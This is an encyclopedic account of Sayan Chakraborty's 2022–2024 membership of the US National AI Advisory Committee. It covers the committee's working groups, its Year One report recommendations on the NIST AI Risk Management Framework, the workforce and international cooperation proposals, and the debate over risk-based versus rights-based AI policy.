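# Sayan Chakraborty and the US National AI Advisory Committee: Service, Recommendations and Policy Views

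## Chakraborty's appointment and role on the committee

Sayan Chakraborty is an American engineer and software executive who led product and technology at Workday, which sells finance and human resources software. From 2022 to 2024, he served on the first National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a panel of outside experts that advises the US President on AI. He retired from Workday in March 2025 and joined the board of the credit-reporting company TransUnion in January 2026.

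Chakraborty studied aerospace engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and began his career at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, working on interplanetary spacecraft. He went on to work on early commercial GPS, spend nearly two decades at start-ups and serve as a vice president at Oracle, according to Workday's company profile, *Sayan Chakraborty*. He then co-founded GridCraft, an analytics company that Workday bought in 2015. TransUnion's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists his later roles at Workday as executive vice president from 2019, co-president from February 2023, and president from December 2024 to March 2025. The Workday profile still lists him as president, but it is out of date. On 25 February 2025, Workday announced his retirement and named Gerrit Kazmaier, formerly of Google Cloud, as his successor (Workday, 2025). In May 2026, Chakraborty was elected to TransUnion's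 board for a term running to the 2027 annual meeting, according to a filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha (2026).

### The committee and its rules

Congress provided for NAIAC in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, part of the defense authorization law for fiscal year 2021. Sources differ on when the committee was formed. HSToday, a homeland security news site, dates it to September 2021, when the Commerce Department called for nominations. The committee's Year One report (NAIAC, 2023) gives April 2022, when the committee had members.

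The committee's task was to advise the President and the National AI Initiative Office (NAIIO), the White House office that Congress set up to coordinate federal AI work. The act lists thirteen subjects for that advice, including US competitiveness, the effects of AI on workers, cooperation with allies, and "accountability and legal rights", which covers both regulatory and nonregulatory ways of overseeing AI. The committee's reports also went to committees of Congress through the Secretary of Commerce. NAIAC could not write rules or give orders to agencies.

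The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, administered the committee and provided its staff support. NIST also wrote the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), voluntary guidance published in January 2023 on how organizations can handle an AI system's risks from design through use. The committee adopted the framework's definition of trustworthy AI for its own report and went on to recommend the framework. The definition requires a system to be valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, "with harmful bias managed".

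The Commerce Department received 487 valid nominations by the deadline of 25 October 2021, and the Secretary of Commerce chose 27 people. NIST announced the names in April 2022, with Chakraborty listed under Workday. The law required a mix of members from academia, companies, nonprofits (including civil rights and disability rights groups) and federal laboratories, as well as some geographic spread. Twelve of the 26 members at the time of the Year One report worked for companies, and a thirteenth, Victoria Espinel, led the software industry's trade association BSA. Some of the corporate members held ethics or privacy posts, such as Paula Goldman at Salesforce and Christina Montgomery at IBM, while Chakraborty's job was to build and run products. Chakraborty was executive vice president of product and technology at the time of the appointment, according to Workday's *How AI and ML Are Powering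 the Future of Work*.

Members served three-year terms without pay. They had to be US citizens and could not be full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. Each nominee the department selected went through a security and conflict-of-interest review, filed a financial disclosure statement, and certified that they were not a registered lobbyist or foreign agent. The certification covered only the nominee, so an executive whose company lobbied on AI policy could still serve.

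Members were classed as "special government employees" under federal conflict-of-interest law. A member could not take part in a federal matter in which they, a spouse, a minor child or their employer had a financial interest. If such a matter came before the committee, the member could not debate or vote on it unless an exception applied or the government granted a waiver. The rule covered general policies as well as disputes that named a company. For Chakraborty, the obvious conflict would have been a proposal that directly affected Workday's business, since the company sells software to employers and one of Chakraborty's two working groups dealt with the workforce.

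Members who mentioned NAIAC while speaking in a personal capacity had to add that their views were their own and did not represent the committee, NIST or the Commerce Department. Chakraborty's interviews and articles from these years are therefore evidence of Chakraborty's own position or Workday's, not the committee's.

### From a working group's draft to a recommendation

NAIAC met for the first time on 4 May 2022, and its chair, Miriam Vogel of the nonprofit EqualAI, announced five working groups, the government technology site MeriTalk reported. They covered trustworthy AI, research and development, the workforce, US competitiveness, and international cooperation. Every member would join two, except Vogel and the vice chair, James Manyika of Google, who belonged to all five because of their positions.

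A working group then reviewed existing laws and programs, took briefings from federal agencies and heard outside experts, partly in public. At the meeting of 12 October 2022, for example, the workforce panel brought together Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, the Cornell scholar Karen Levy, and Daniel Chasen of the HR Policy Association. The international panel paired Gerard de Graaf, the European Union's senior digital envoy in San Francisco, with Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution. Members of the public could also submit written comments, and the committee had received 51 by March 2023.

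Next the group wrote a draft for the full committee. Because NAIAC fell under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the government had to announce meetings in advance and open them to the public. A Federal Register notice (2023) announced an online meeting on 13 December at which working groups would report their progress and the committee would then deliberate on draft findings and recommendations.

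NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Meeting Minutes* (2024) show the final stage. On 22 February 2024 the committee considered drafts from its law enforcement subcommittee, a separate panel that Congress had also required. The subcommittee's members had already approved the drafts unanimously. One draft dealt with the inventories in which federal agencies list their uses of AI. Agencies could leave out "common commercial products", and the subcommittee wanted to narrow that exception so that police tools affecting people's rights or safety would still appear. After a subcommittee member introduced the draft and the committee asked questions, the two groups agreed to change the title. Vogel then called a vote. With a quorum present, each member could approve, approve with edits or recuse themselves, and a majority was enough to pass the draft. Seven members approved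 it unchanged, eleven approved it with edits, one recused themselves and five were absent.

The edits could change a draft's substance. A second draft that day would have required "external review" when an agency left a tool out of its inventory because it considered the tool too sensitive to disclose. Members changed "external review" to "oversight" to make clear that people inside government would do the reviewing.

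Documents that did not go through this process have a different status, even where their titles look similar. NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), an archive list from January 2025, separates formal recommendations from what NIST calls "non-decisional" documents. An October 2023 text on applying the AI RMF in a way that respects rights is on both lists, as a committee recommendation and as a working group paper. NIST lists the Year One report as non-decisional. NAIAC described the report's contents as the consensus of the full committee, but cautioned that they did not necessarily represent the complete opinion of each member or of the member's organization.

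In a letter in the autumn of 2022, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked NAIAC to publish all the documents prepared for its members, to give the public a meaningful part in its work, and either to justify hiring a private contractor to write its report or to have the members write it themselves (CAIDP, 2022). The complaint about the contractor matters for anyone trying to trace a passage to one person, because NAIAC credited the working groups with developing the content but did not identify who wrote individual passages.

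### Two working groups and the co-chair question

The Year One report lists Chakraborty in two working groups. The first, Supporting the U.S. Workforce and Providing Opportunity, looked at how to prepare workers for AI across the economy. Trooper Sanders, chief executive of the nonprofit Benefits Data Trust, chaired the nine-member group. The second, International Cooperation, had ten members and dealt with aligning policy and standards with allies and lowering barriers to trade. Its first chair was Zoë Baird of the Markle Foundation, who resigned from NAIAC in October 2022 to take a post at the Commerce Department. Keith Strier of the chip company Nvidia succeeded her.

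Only two other members had the same two assignments as Chakraborty, a Workday executive: Amanda Ballantyne, who directs the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of labor unions, and Frank Pasquale, a law professor and prominent critic of opaque algorithms. Whatever the two groups sent to the full committee therefore came from a mix of business, labor and academic members. Chakraborty was not in the trustworthy AI group, which covered how to assess, evaluate and govern AI systems. That group's work was closest to the dispute over risk management and enforceable rights, so the roster offers little evidence that Chakraborty helped shape the committee's position on it.

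The Year One report lists Chakraborty as an ordinary member in both rosters, although some accounts of his career say he co-chaired a working group. The report does use the title of co-chair for Ayanna Howard and Ashley Llorens in the research and development group.

The committee reorganized soon afterwards. In June 2023 it planned to realign around nine focus areas, according to NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report*. By February 2024 five groups were reporting to the full committee. That month's minutes list Haniyeh Mahmoudian as a co-chair of the AI futures group and Espinel as a co-chair of the international group. By September 2024 Chakraborty had left, and that month's agenda lists Sanders and Ballantyne as co-chairs of the workforce group (NAIAC, 2024). None of these documents lists all the chairs for the second half of 2023, so Chakraborty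 could conceivably have been a co-chair for a short time in those months.

The company biographies make a leadership role less likely. Workday (2023), announcing Chakraborty's promotion to co-president that February, mentioned only that Chakraborty "holds a seat" on NAIAC. Workday's later profile lists Chakraborty as a "former member", and TransUnion told its shareholders in 2026 that Chakraborty had advised the White House on AI policy "as a member" of the committee. Companies usually have good reason to include a leadership title. Without a committee document that supports the claim, it is safest to describe Chakraborty as a member of two working groups.

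### When the service ended

A full term would have run until the spring of 2025, but Chakraborty left about a year earlier. The minutes from 22 February 2024 still include Chakraborty among the 24 names on the voting roll. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024), from May of that year, lists 23 members, and Chakraborty's is the only name missing.

Chakraborty's membership therefore ended between 22 February and the publication of the May report, after roughly two years. Active participation may have stopped sooner. The committee held four votes at its February meeting, and the minutes mark Chakraborty "not present" at each. Goldman missed the same votes but is listed as attending online, whereas Chakraborty is not on the attendance list at all. A roll can also still include a member who has already resigned. However, one absence is weak evidence, and four other members also missed the first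 vote.

Neither document gives a reason for the departure. Chakraborty remained at Workday for about another year afterward. It was not unusual for members to leave early. Baird left in 2022, and two more members of the Year One committee, Pasquale and Yll Bajraktari, were off the roll by February 2024.

Chakraborty was on the committee when it issued its Year One report and the ten formal recommendations that NIST's archive dates from August to December 2023. The archive lists the recommendations' titles and months but no votes, so membership at the time doesn't prove that Chakraborty supported any particular one. Chakraborty was no longer a member when the committee passed three recommendations in February 2024, and did not vote on them.

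## What the Year One report recommended

The Year One report was the committee's main work while Chakraborty was a member. The committee presented a final draft at its 25 April 2023 meeting. The finished version is dated May 2023, and NIST announced it on 22 June. Rich Press, a NIST spokesperson, said in Nextgov's *First AI advisory committee report stresses getting regulatory balance right* (2023) that the President and NAIIO would decide how to apply the recommendations.

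NAIAC (2023) set out 14 objectives, with 24 recommended actions for meeting them, under four themes. It presented these as the consensus of the committee's 26 members, although four members added a joint statement asking for a firmer commitment to rights.

| Theme | Objectives | Actions | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI | 5 | 10 | The AI RMF, federal leadership, small organizations, civil rights enforcement |
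| Research and development | 3 | 3 | Social effects of AI, tracking progress, shared computing |
| Workforce | 2 | 6 | Labor market data, federal hiring and training, immigration |
| International cooperation | 4 | 5 | Alliances, the AI RMF abroad, diplomacy, joint research, climate |

The report organized the work of five working groups under four themes. The group on US competitiveness had studied how NAIIO worked and how the government coordinated its AI activities, and the report placed those subjects under trustworthy AI. This is probably why that theme has so many actions.

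### The committee's reasoning

The committee argued that AI could widen economic opportunity or deepen existing inequality, and that federal policy would help determine which. One of its examples was hiring software, which could open jobs to more people but could also repeat past discrimination faster and on a larger scale.

In their opening letter, Vogel and Manyika wrote that good governance begins with agreement on standards and best practices. An organization should weigh a system's risks and benefits for a particular use and audience before deciding whether to build or deploy it. A risk-based approach starts with this assessment and sets stricter duties for uses with greater likely harm.

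The committee also listed core beliefs that sound more like rights. It said people should have strong defenses against algorithmic discrimination, know when an automated system is making a decision about them, and always have some recourse, such as a human who can intervene. These beliefs closely follow the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, nonbinding principles that the White House published in October 2022. But to put these beliefs into practice, the committee mostly recommended guidance, staffing and funding.

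### The AI RMF pilot

In the report's first action, the committee recommended that the White House encourage all federal agencies to adopt the AI RMF, which NIST had released a few months earlier, or a similar framework. It also proposed a pilot program that would go beyond encouragement.

The Year One report recommended that the President begin by issuing an executive order directing at least three agencies to implement the AI RMF, which was otherwise voluntary. An agency that wanted software to screen job applicants, for instance, might use the framework to check for possible bias when defining the software's task, when choosing a vendor, and once the software was in use.

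Within a year, the agencies would report what they had learned, including the difficulties, benefits and potential for wider use across government. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency budgets and management for the President, would then set up a review involving several agencies, though NAIIO or another suitable body could do so instead. The reviewers would judge how well the framework had worked and look for ways to expand its use. They could also consider changes to the approach as NIST released new versions.

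The plan was cautious and sensibly ordered, but the committee did not name the agencies, define success or propose comparing projects that used the AI RMF with projects that did not. The agencies would report on their own experience within one year, a deadline that did not apply to the review that followed. A pilot like this could show whether officials found the framework workable, but it would be much less likely to show whether the framework prevented harm.

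For companies, the committee suggested training, shared best practices, purchasing rules and conditions on federal funding. For example, OMB could guide agencies to ensure that contractors had adopted the AI RMF or a similar framework. Adoption would remain voluntary for companies that did not want federal money.

### Federal leadership and research

Much of the trustworthy AI theme dealt with leadership. NAIIO had been without a director since August 2022, and the Biden administration had never filled the post of US chief technology officer. For most of its existence, NAIIO had relied on the equivalent of three full-time employees on loan from other agencies. The committee asked for at least six permanent, full-time staff with expertise in AI governance and in coordinating the executive branch.

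It also proposed two new bodies or posts at the top of government:

- A Chief Responsible AI Officer, based in OMB or NAIIO, would put trustworthy AI principles into practice across agencies and develop a common strategy.
- An Emerging Technology Council, possibly led by the Vice President, would coordinate technology policy. It would give equal weight to civil rights and equity, the economy, and national security.

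Below that level, each agency would have a senior official with enough authority to decide whether an AI tool was appropriate at all. The committee had evidence that existing arrangements were not working. An earlier executive order had required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating AI, but 36 of the 40 agencies in one conservative count had not. Of 23 large agencies known to use AI, 13 had not published the inventory of uses that another order required.

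Under the same theme, the committee recommended that an interagency task force set up a jointly funded public-private body to give small and medium-sized organizations free methods and training. For civil rights, it wanted at least $4.45 million more for the Justice Department, whose budget request for AI-related work listed one existing attorney and sought 15 more. But Congress had already funded 16 attorney positions for fiscal year 2023, and the department was now asking for 25, according to Nextgov's *President’s AI advisory committee says the government needs clearer leadership* (2023). The committee also asked the government to determine whether investigators needed more power to demand documents from companies, because outsiders often cannot see what data an AI tool uses or how it affects different groups.

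Under its research theme, the committee called for more work on how AI systems behave in their social setting, including whether AI is the right answer to a problem at all. It also proposed an observatory to track AI progress and federal spending. It endorsed an existing plan for a national research resource that would give students, nonprofits and small businesses access to data and computing power, but warned against building it in a way that concentrated more power in industry.

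### The workforce proposals

Chakraborty belonged to the working group behind this theme. In a personal statement at the back of the report, Chakraborty mentions tools that help workers and employers respond to economic change but does not claim credit for any proposal.

The committee had heard sharply different views of workplace AI at its October 2022 panel. The fullest account comes from the HR Policy Association, the employers' group that Daniel Chasen represented, so it gives his case in the most detail. Chasen described companies using AI to find training for their staff, arrange flexible schedules and reach capable candidates with unusual backgrounds. He supported standard guidelines but opposed mandatory audits by outside firms, arguing that accepted standards for measuring bias did not yet exist.

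Karen Levy countered that some of these tools shift the burden of inefficiency onto workers instead of removing it. Productivity-monitoring software pushes people toward work it can count, because it cannot measure thought or conversations with customers. Levy said truckers with decades of safe driving were among the most likely to leave over the technology. Randi Weingarten wanted workers involved in decisions about AI and saw more tools that took away their autonomy than helped them.

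The final recommendations are closer to Chasen's hopes for better matching of people and jobs than to the worries about monitoring. None of the workforce actions would limit surveillance or give employees a say in which systems their employer adopts, but the committee did ask the Labor Department to study gig workers' well-being and their exposure to harm from technology.

**Labor market data.** The committee cited an estimate that at least a third of the work in about 60 percent of jobs could be automated by 2030. Workers who had to change jobs would need to know which skills local employers wanted, and employers would need to find people with those skills but perhaps without the usual degree. The federal Workforce and Labor Market Information system, which the Labor Department runs with the states, relied heavily on surveys. It often described the national labor market well, but it was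 too slow and not detailed enough to describe a particular region.

The committee therefore asked the department to collect data closer to real time and in enough detail for states and localities. AI tools could then use the data to identify skills in demand and suggest what displaced workers might learn. The committee cited the fiscal 2023 budget request for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which was $673.4 million, compared with $587 million the year before. It called for continued "robust support", including more for state computer systems, but did not estimate what the modernization would cost.

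More detailed data about local jobs can also make individuals easier to identify, so the committee wanted the Labor Department to follow rules that bind the Census Bureau. Under those rules, the department could use the data only for statistical purposes and could not publish anything that identified a person or a business.

**A digital service academy.** The government was short of people with digital skills. In 2021, one agency told congressional auditors that it had more than 2,000 openings for them. The government could not match private-sector salaries, and slow hiring and security clearances made it even harder to compete with other employers.

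To train new people, the committee adopted a proposal for a United States Digital Service Academy from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an earlier federal advisory body. The academy would award degrees, like the military academies, and start with a class of about 500. Graduates would owe the government five years of service. The committee broadened the commission's technical curriculum to include public administration and the social side of technology. Because 500 graduates a year would be too few, it also suggested an agreement with existing colleges, whose students could earn AI-related degrees in return for five years of work in federal, state, local or tribal government.

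Even if an academy opened quickly, its first students would need several years to graduate. The committee gave no budget or opening date.

**Training for current civil servants.** The committee wanted the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, to create recognized careers in AI, data science and software. Part of this was overdue, because a 2020 act had required the office to establish a job category for AI by July 2022. The committee also wanted roles for AI ethicists and for specialists who would apply AI in fields such as civil rights and workplace safety.

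Agencies would also reward staff for taking relevant courses, including some in the social sciences. A basic introduction to AI, modeled on a free Finnish course called Elements of AI, would teach employees what the technology can do and how to question its output. The committee saw a chance to improve diversity as well, because people of color made up nearly 40 percent of the federal workforce but only 23 percent of career senior executives.

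**Short-term recruitment.** The committee wanted to strengthen existing schemes, such as the US Digital Service and the Presidential Innovation Fellows, for specialists who would serve for a while but did not want a government career. Another option, also from the earlier commission, was a civilian reserve corps whose members would work for an agency for up to 38 days a year as advisers, instructors or developers. The corps would bring in expertise much sooner than an academy could, but each member would contribute only a little time.

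**Immigration.** People born abroad made up more than half of the US AI workforce and about 66 percent of US graduates in AI, but many could not stay. The government capped H-1B visas, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, at 65,000 a year plus 20,000 for people with graduate degrees, and allocated them by lottery. Permanent residency had quotas for each country, so Indian applicants faced waits of decades even though Indians made up 38 percent of AI graduate students.

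The committee asked the government to lower these barriers but did not propose a new cap, a change to the quotas or a particular bill. It listed this action under the objective of building a federal workforce, although its argument was about the needs of the whole economy.

The workforce theme was narrower than its title suggests. Five of its six actions came under the federal workforce objective, and the sixth was about data. Government Technology's *National AI Committee* reported that Reggie Townsend of the software company SAS, another member of the working group, told a Brookings Institution panel that "there will be displacement". For private-sector workers who lost their jobs, the report recommended better information about where to look for work, but no new income support or retraining program.

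### The international proposals

Chakraborty's second working group dealt with the AI rules that other governments were already writing. EU member states had agreed a common position on the proposed AI Act in December 2022, Canada was advancing its own legislation, and China had restricted AI-generated media. The committee saw a risk that countries with different values would set the rules, and a more practical risk that US companies would face different requirements in every market.

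To address both, the committee recommended promoting the AI RMF abroad. It proposed funding NIST and the State Department to provide official translations, workshops at international institutions and technical help for foreign governments. The committee reasoned that many governments were starting to view AI in terms of risk, so a shared method for managing risk could make their rules easier to reconcile. US companies that already used the method would then find it easier to comply abroad. The committee took NIST's similar work with its cybersecurity framework as proof that the idea could work.

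A common vocabulary helps regulators compare their approaches, but they can still disagree about whether a particular use of AI should be legal. The EU's proposal was also risk-based, but it would be binding law, so a company could follow the AI RMF and still have further duties in Europe.

The committee recommended more staff and training for two new State Department offices, the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, established in April 2022, and the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology, established in January 2023. Congress had already directed the department to give the bureau the full amount the administration had requested for 2023. The committee considered this too little to hire experts and train diplomats, and called urgently for more money without naming a sum.

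The proposal for a Multilateral AI Research Institute was much more concrete. The National Science Foundation would establish it with the State Department. The institute would have at least one physical center in the United States and links to universities and laboratories elsewhere. The committee suggested nine allies as founding members, including Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, and wanted the institute to work with the European Union as well. It asked Congress to authorize the institute formally and provide at least $60 million over five years, although it noted that the foundation already had the legal authority to begin.

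Working group member Swami Sivasubramanian of Amazon Web Services said at the Brookings panel that joint research gives like-minded countries a chance to develop safeguards that reflect shared values, Government Technology reported. Townsend wanted to offer collaboration to less like-minded countries too. The committee's plan allowed emerging economies to join, but the founders it listed were wealthy allies.

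The climate coalition was the least developed of these ideas, and the committee did not suggest members, a budget or a first project. Climate models worked well for the whole planet but poorly for local effects, which made them less useful to individual governments. AI could help by running detailed simulations of the Earth, known as digital twins, but the computing would use large amounts of electricity and water. The committee wanted the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the State Department to bring countries together on both problems.

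### Omissions and missing details

The largest acknowledged gap was criminal justice. Vogel and Manyika wrote that the committee had left police and court uses of AI to the law enforcement subcommittee. Vogel had approved its creation in May 2022, but its members were not appointed until April 2023, the month of the final draft. The committee therefore made no recommendations on facial recognition or other police tools in its first year.

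The report also contained little specifically about generative AI, even though ChatGPT had become widely known while the committee was working. The members promised to take it up in the next two years, and Vogel said they would meet more often because the government could not wait for a second annual report. The committee put off a fuller review of how agencies buy commercial AI. It mentioned existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) mainly as a subject for further research. None of its 24 recommended actions was for Congress to pass a law setting general duties for companies that develop or use AI.

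The recommended actions varied widely in how specific they were. Only two included a dollar figure for new funding, $4.45 million for civil rights enforcement and $60 million for the research institute. Elsewhere the committee asked for "adequate" or "sufficient" funds. It usually named a responsible agency but left some important choices open, such as where to place the Chief Responsible AI Officer, because it said the right arrangement depended on relationships inside the White House. Agencies in the AI RMF pilot had one year to report and the research observatory would publish at least every three years, but most of the other proposals had no deadline.

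## Risk management or enforceable rights

NAIAC's members agreed on most of the Year One report's recommendations, but they disagreed about where federal AI policy should start. Some wanted organizations to assess each use of AI and manage its risks, while others wanted to start with the rights of the people affected and protect those rights by law. Chakraborty's published writing places him closer to the first group, although he never argued for that approach in detail.

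### Chakraborty's position

Chakraborty's own views on federal AI policy are thinly documented, mostly in two short statements. The first, *Workday's Vision for AI*, appeared on Workday's blog in April 2022, a week after the Commerce Department announced the appointments. In it, he argued that AI would deliver its benefits only if people trusted it, and wrote, "We advocate for risk-based, globally-harmonized approaches to AI governance." His examples were the AI RMF, which NIST had not yet finished, and "a thoughtful approach" to the European Union's proposed AI Act.

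The "we" in that sentence refers to Workday. Chakraborty said he was joining the committee in a personal capacity, but he presented the policy positions as the company's. He presumably agreed with them, since he signed the post. Still, the post is better evidence of what Workday wanted than of what Chakraborty would argue for in a working group. He didn't say which parts of the AI Act he would keep or change. The Act was going to be binding law, so Workday was at least not rejecting regulation outright.

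The second statement is his personal contribution to the Year One report of May 2023. He wrote that AI could extend human abilities and reduce low-value work, but could also have "unintended and negative consequences". He called for "balanced frameworks and regulatory approaches" that would build trust without giving up innovation or competitiveness, and said policy had to keep pace with the technology.

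This position is more general than the one in the blog post, where Chakraborty mentioned the AI RMF and harmonization. He did not discuss discrimination or what should happen to a company that ignores a voluntary framework in either statement. Other members from industry were more specific in the same pages of the report. Espinel urged the government to spur private companies to adopt the AI RMF, and Montgomery wrote that IBM had advocated risk-based regulation.

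Other people also spoke for Workday. The record of a 31 October 2023 hearing before the Senate subcommittee on employment and workplace safety lists Josh Lannin, a Workday vice president, as a witness (U.S. Senate, 2023). His testimony and the company's lobbying are evidence of Workday's positions, and attributing those positions to Chakraborty would be a mistake.

### The case for starting with rights

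Four members wrote a joint statement for the Year One report: Janet Haven, executive director of the research institute Data & Society; Liz O'Sullivan, chief executive of Vera, a company that helps manage the risks of algorithms; Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO; and Frank Pasquale of Brooklyn Law School. Data & Society published the statement separately on 24 April 2023, the day before the committee presented its final draft.

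In *Member Perspective*, Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2023) welcomed many of the recommendations as useful for immediate needs and called the steps that agencies and the President had already taken positive and important. They objected that the committee had no foundation for its longer-term work. They had asked it to adopt a rights-based framework like the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, because such values would hold up as the technology changed. The report only referred to the Blueprint, and they called that "insufficient".

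They thought executive action was too weak given how much money, data, computing power and talent AI companies had gathered, and that Congress therefore needed to pass laws, starting with basic data privacy protections for citizens and noncitizens. After that they wanted public-interest audits with public participation, and impact assessments that led to redress for people harmed. They also asked for new protections for workers whose employers use algorithms to hire, monitor and fire them, especially in low-wage jobs.

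In their short statement, the four members referred to "overwhelming evidence" of AI's effects on society without citing any. They did not say who would carry out the audits or what would happen to a company that failed one. They acknowledged that the committee was divided and argued that the public deserved to see the differences and join the debate. Public interest was evident that month when Brookings (2023) held a panel with committee members. The host said hundreds of questions had come in online, more than for any earlier public program there.

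The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) had made a similar case from outside the committee. In a letter of 3 March 2023, CAIDP (2023) asked NAIAC to recommend legislation that would put the Blueprint into effect. The Blueprint has five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. CAIDP pointed out that President Biden had already called for laws on algorithmic transparency and bias, so the committee would only be carrying forward his agenda. It also wanted OMB to begin overdue rulemaking on how federal agencies use AI.

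The committee partly met these requests. It urged the government to carry out its overdue obligations, including OMB's, and listed the Blueprint among the tools for the proposed Chief Responsible AI Officer. It did not ask Congress to turn the Blueprint into law.

### Whether voluntary frameworks work without enforcement

An organization that ignores the AI RMF faces no penalty. The framework's supporters expected it to spread anyway, with some government encouragement. NAIAC reported that California was already using it and that civil rights organizations had received it well. But the framework was only a few months old, and the committee offered no evidence that organizations using it caused less harm.

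Most federal agencies had not followed executive orders to publish AI plans and inventories. By the broadest count, about 80 percent of the 220 agencies that might have been required to publish an inventory had not done so, although the order did not make clear whether an agency with nothing to list had to report that. If agencies neglect a binding order when they face no consequences, companies may well neglect a voluntary framework. The same evidence counts against relying on new legislation alone, because these agencies already had a legal duty but no one to enforce it.

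Enforcement was possible under existing law. The Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had warned that hiring software could violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. The Justice Department had also supported a challenge to software that screened rental applicants and settled with Meta over allegations of discriminatory advertising.

Evidence was difficult to get, which is why the committee had asked about wider powers to demand documents. The EEOC could already subpoena records in job discrimination cases, and the Justice Department had similar powers for antitrust and fraud. Risk management could also help, because a company that has tested its software and kept the results has records for an investigator to examine.

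### Whether rating risks can protect rights

NIST let organizations that use the AI RMF decide how much risk to accept. It called this "risk tolerance" and noted that it would vary with the organization and the use. Users can also write a "profile" that adapts the framework to a setting such as hiring or fair housing, but the profile still depends on the user's risk tolerance and resources.

If an employer's screening software wrongly rejects a few applicants because of a disability, a manager might compare that number with the cost of fixing the software and decide to accept the errors. But a low error rate does not justify any of those rejections, because the law protects each person from discrimination. This is the strongest reason not to let the organization that benefits from a system decide alone how much harm is tolerable.

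In a related objection to the framework's second draft, the ACLU, a civil liberties group, said that NIST's list of the people involved in an AI system did not identify the people whose data the system used, even though that data often came from marginalized communities. The draft was written primarily for the organizations that build and run AI systems, and it gave the people affected by them a consultative role.

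Still, rights are hard to protect without measurement. A common type of discrimination claim is "disparate impact", in which an apparently neutral practice harms one group more than others, and proving it usually means comparing results across groups. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and a NAIAC member, argued in the Year One report that better measurement would make effective policy easier to design. Risk assessment can also catch faults before anyone is hurt, whereas lawsuits usually come afterward. It can cover problems, such as unreliable software, that may not violate anyone's civil rights.

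The four members accepted much of this, since the impact assessments they wanted are a form of risk assessment. They disagreed with supporters of a purely voluntary approach about who should set the limit and whether anyone should be able to enforce it.

### Who gains from harmonized rules

In an April 2022 post, Chakraborty called for global harmonization, and the Year One report recommended promoting the AI RMF abroad. Harmonization appeals to a company like Workday because designing and documenting a product once is cheaper than doing it again for each country. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) likewise asked NIST to align the framework with international standards so that organizations would manage risk more consistently.

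Consistency can also help the public, since regulators can learn from each other's cases. But the benefit depends on what countries agree to share. CAIDP also wanted international alignment, and asked for it to cover legal values and fundamental rights. It considered the focus on technical standards in US-EU talks "far too narrow".

Article 22 of the EU's data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If the United States had harmonized with that rule, Americans would have gained a protection they could invoke against a company. Sharing the AI RMF would give companies in both places a common method, but it would give individuals nothing to enforce. Lower costs for suppliers are a benefit, but they are not evidence that the public is better protected.

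### Joining the two approaches

In October 2023 the committee tried to build rights into the AI RMF itself. The work came from a new working group on rights-respecting AI, made up of Ballantyne, Pasquale, and co-chairs Haven and O'Sullivan. The same four had written the joint statement.

Their supporting paper, which the committee discussed on 12 September, started from the Year One report's advice that agencies adopt the AI RMF. *Implementing the NIST AI RMF With a Rights-Respecting Approach* (Haven, O’Sullivan and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so an agency using it would have to choose a level. NIST also advised organizations to stop developing or using a system whose risks were unacceptable, so an agency had to decide what "unacceptable" meant. The group argued that civil rights had been part of national citizenship since the Civil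 Rights Act of 1866, and that the government had to protect them when it made this choice.

NAIAC's formal recommendation, *Implementing the NIST AI RMF with a Rights-Respecting Approach* (2023), turned the argument into three steps for agencies. It began with the principle that "AI cannot be used in ways that violate civil rights."

1. Agencies whose work affects civil rights should set their risk tolerance to meet that standard. If even the best available technology falls short, an agency can decide not to use AI.
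2. Each agency should define what algorithmic discrimination looks like in its own field, with examples, and advise companies on how to reduce it.
3. Regulators should have the technical staff to investigate. They should consider a specialized office, perhaps modeled on the Federal Trade Commission's Office of Technology.

A housing agency, for example, would first describe how tenant-screening software might discriminate. It would apply that description to any such software it used, and its investigators would use the same description when they examined private landlords. Those landlords would still have to follow civil rights law, but using the AI RMF would remain voluntary for them.

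This improved on the Year One pilot, which had left each agency's risk tolerance open. It also addressed part of the four members' complaint by tying the framework to laws the government could already enforce. But the compromise opens with an absolute principle and then has agencies set an "appropriate" tolerance and "minimize" the risk of violations. An agency could therefore still disagree with the people affected about how much risk was acceptable. The committee also did not propose a privacy law, new limits on monitoring workers or a new way for individuals to sue.

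How Chakraborty voted is unknown. The rights advocates did not abandon risk management afterward. In February 2024, Haven's organization, Data & Society (2024), asked NIST to preserve and expand the AI RMF's coverage of social effects when writing guidance on generative AI. The U.S. Department of State's *Risk Management Profile for AI and Human Rights* also combines the framework with human rights checks, but it is voluntary.

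### Company interests

A more basic objection is that executives should not advise on rules their employers will have to follow. Workday sells human resources software and entered the federal market in 2022, so it had an interest in both how the government regulates workplace AI and what agencies require from their suppliers.

Some of the Year One recommendations could plausibly have helped a company in that position. If agencies favored contractors that had adopted the AI RMF, a large supplier could usually afford the work, but the committee expected that small businesses might struggle with it. The report left out stronger protections for workers whose employers manage them with algorithms. Those protections could have raised costs for companies that sell workplace software.

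These are reasons for scrutiny, but they do not show that Chakraborty did anything improper. No evidence has emerged that he shaped a recommendation to benefit Workday. The workforce group also included Ballantyne and Pasquale, so the missing protections cannot be attributed to him alone. Members also may not have written the text themselves. According to CAIDP, NIST planned to have a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, draft reports from the members' input for the committee to review and approve.

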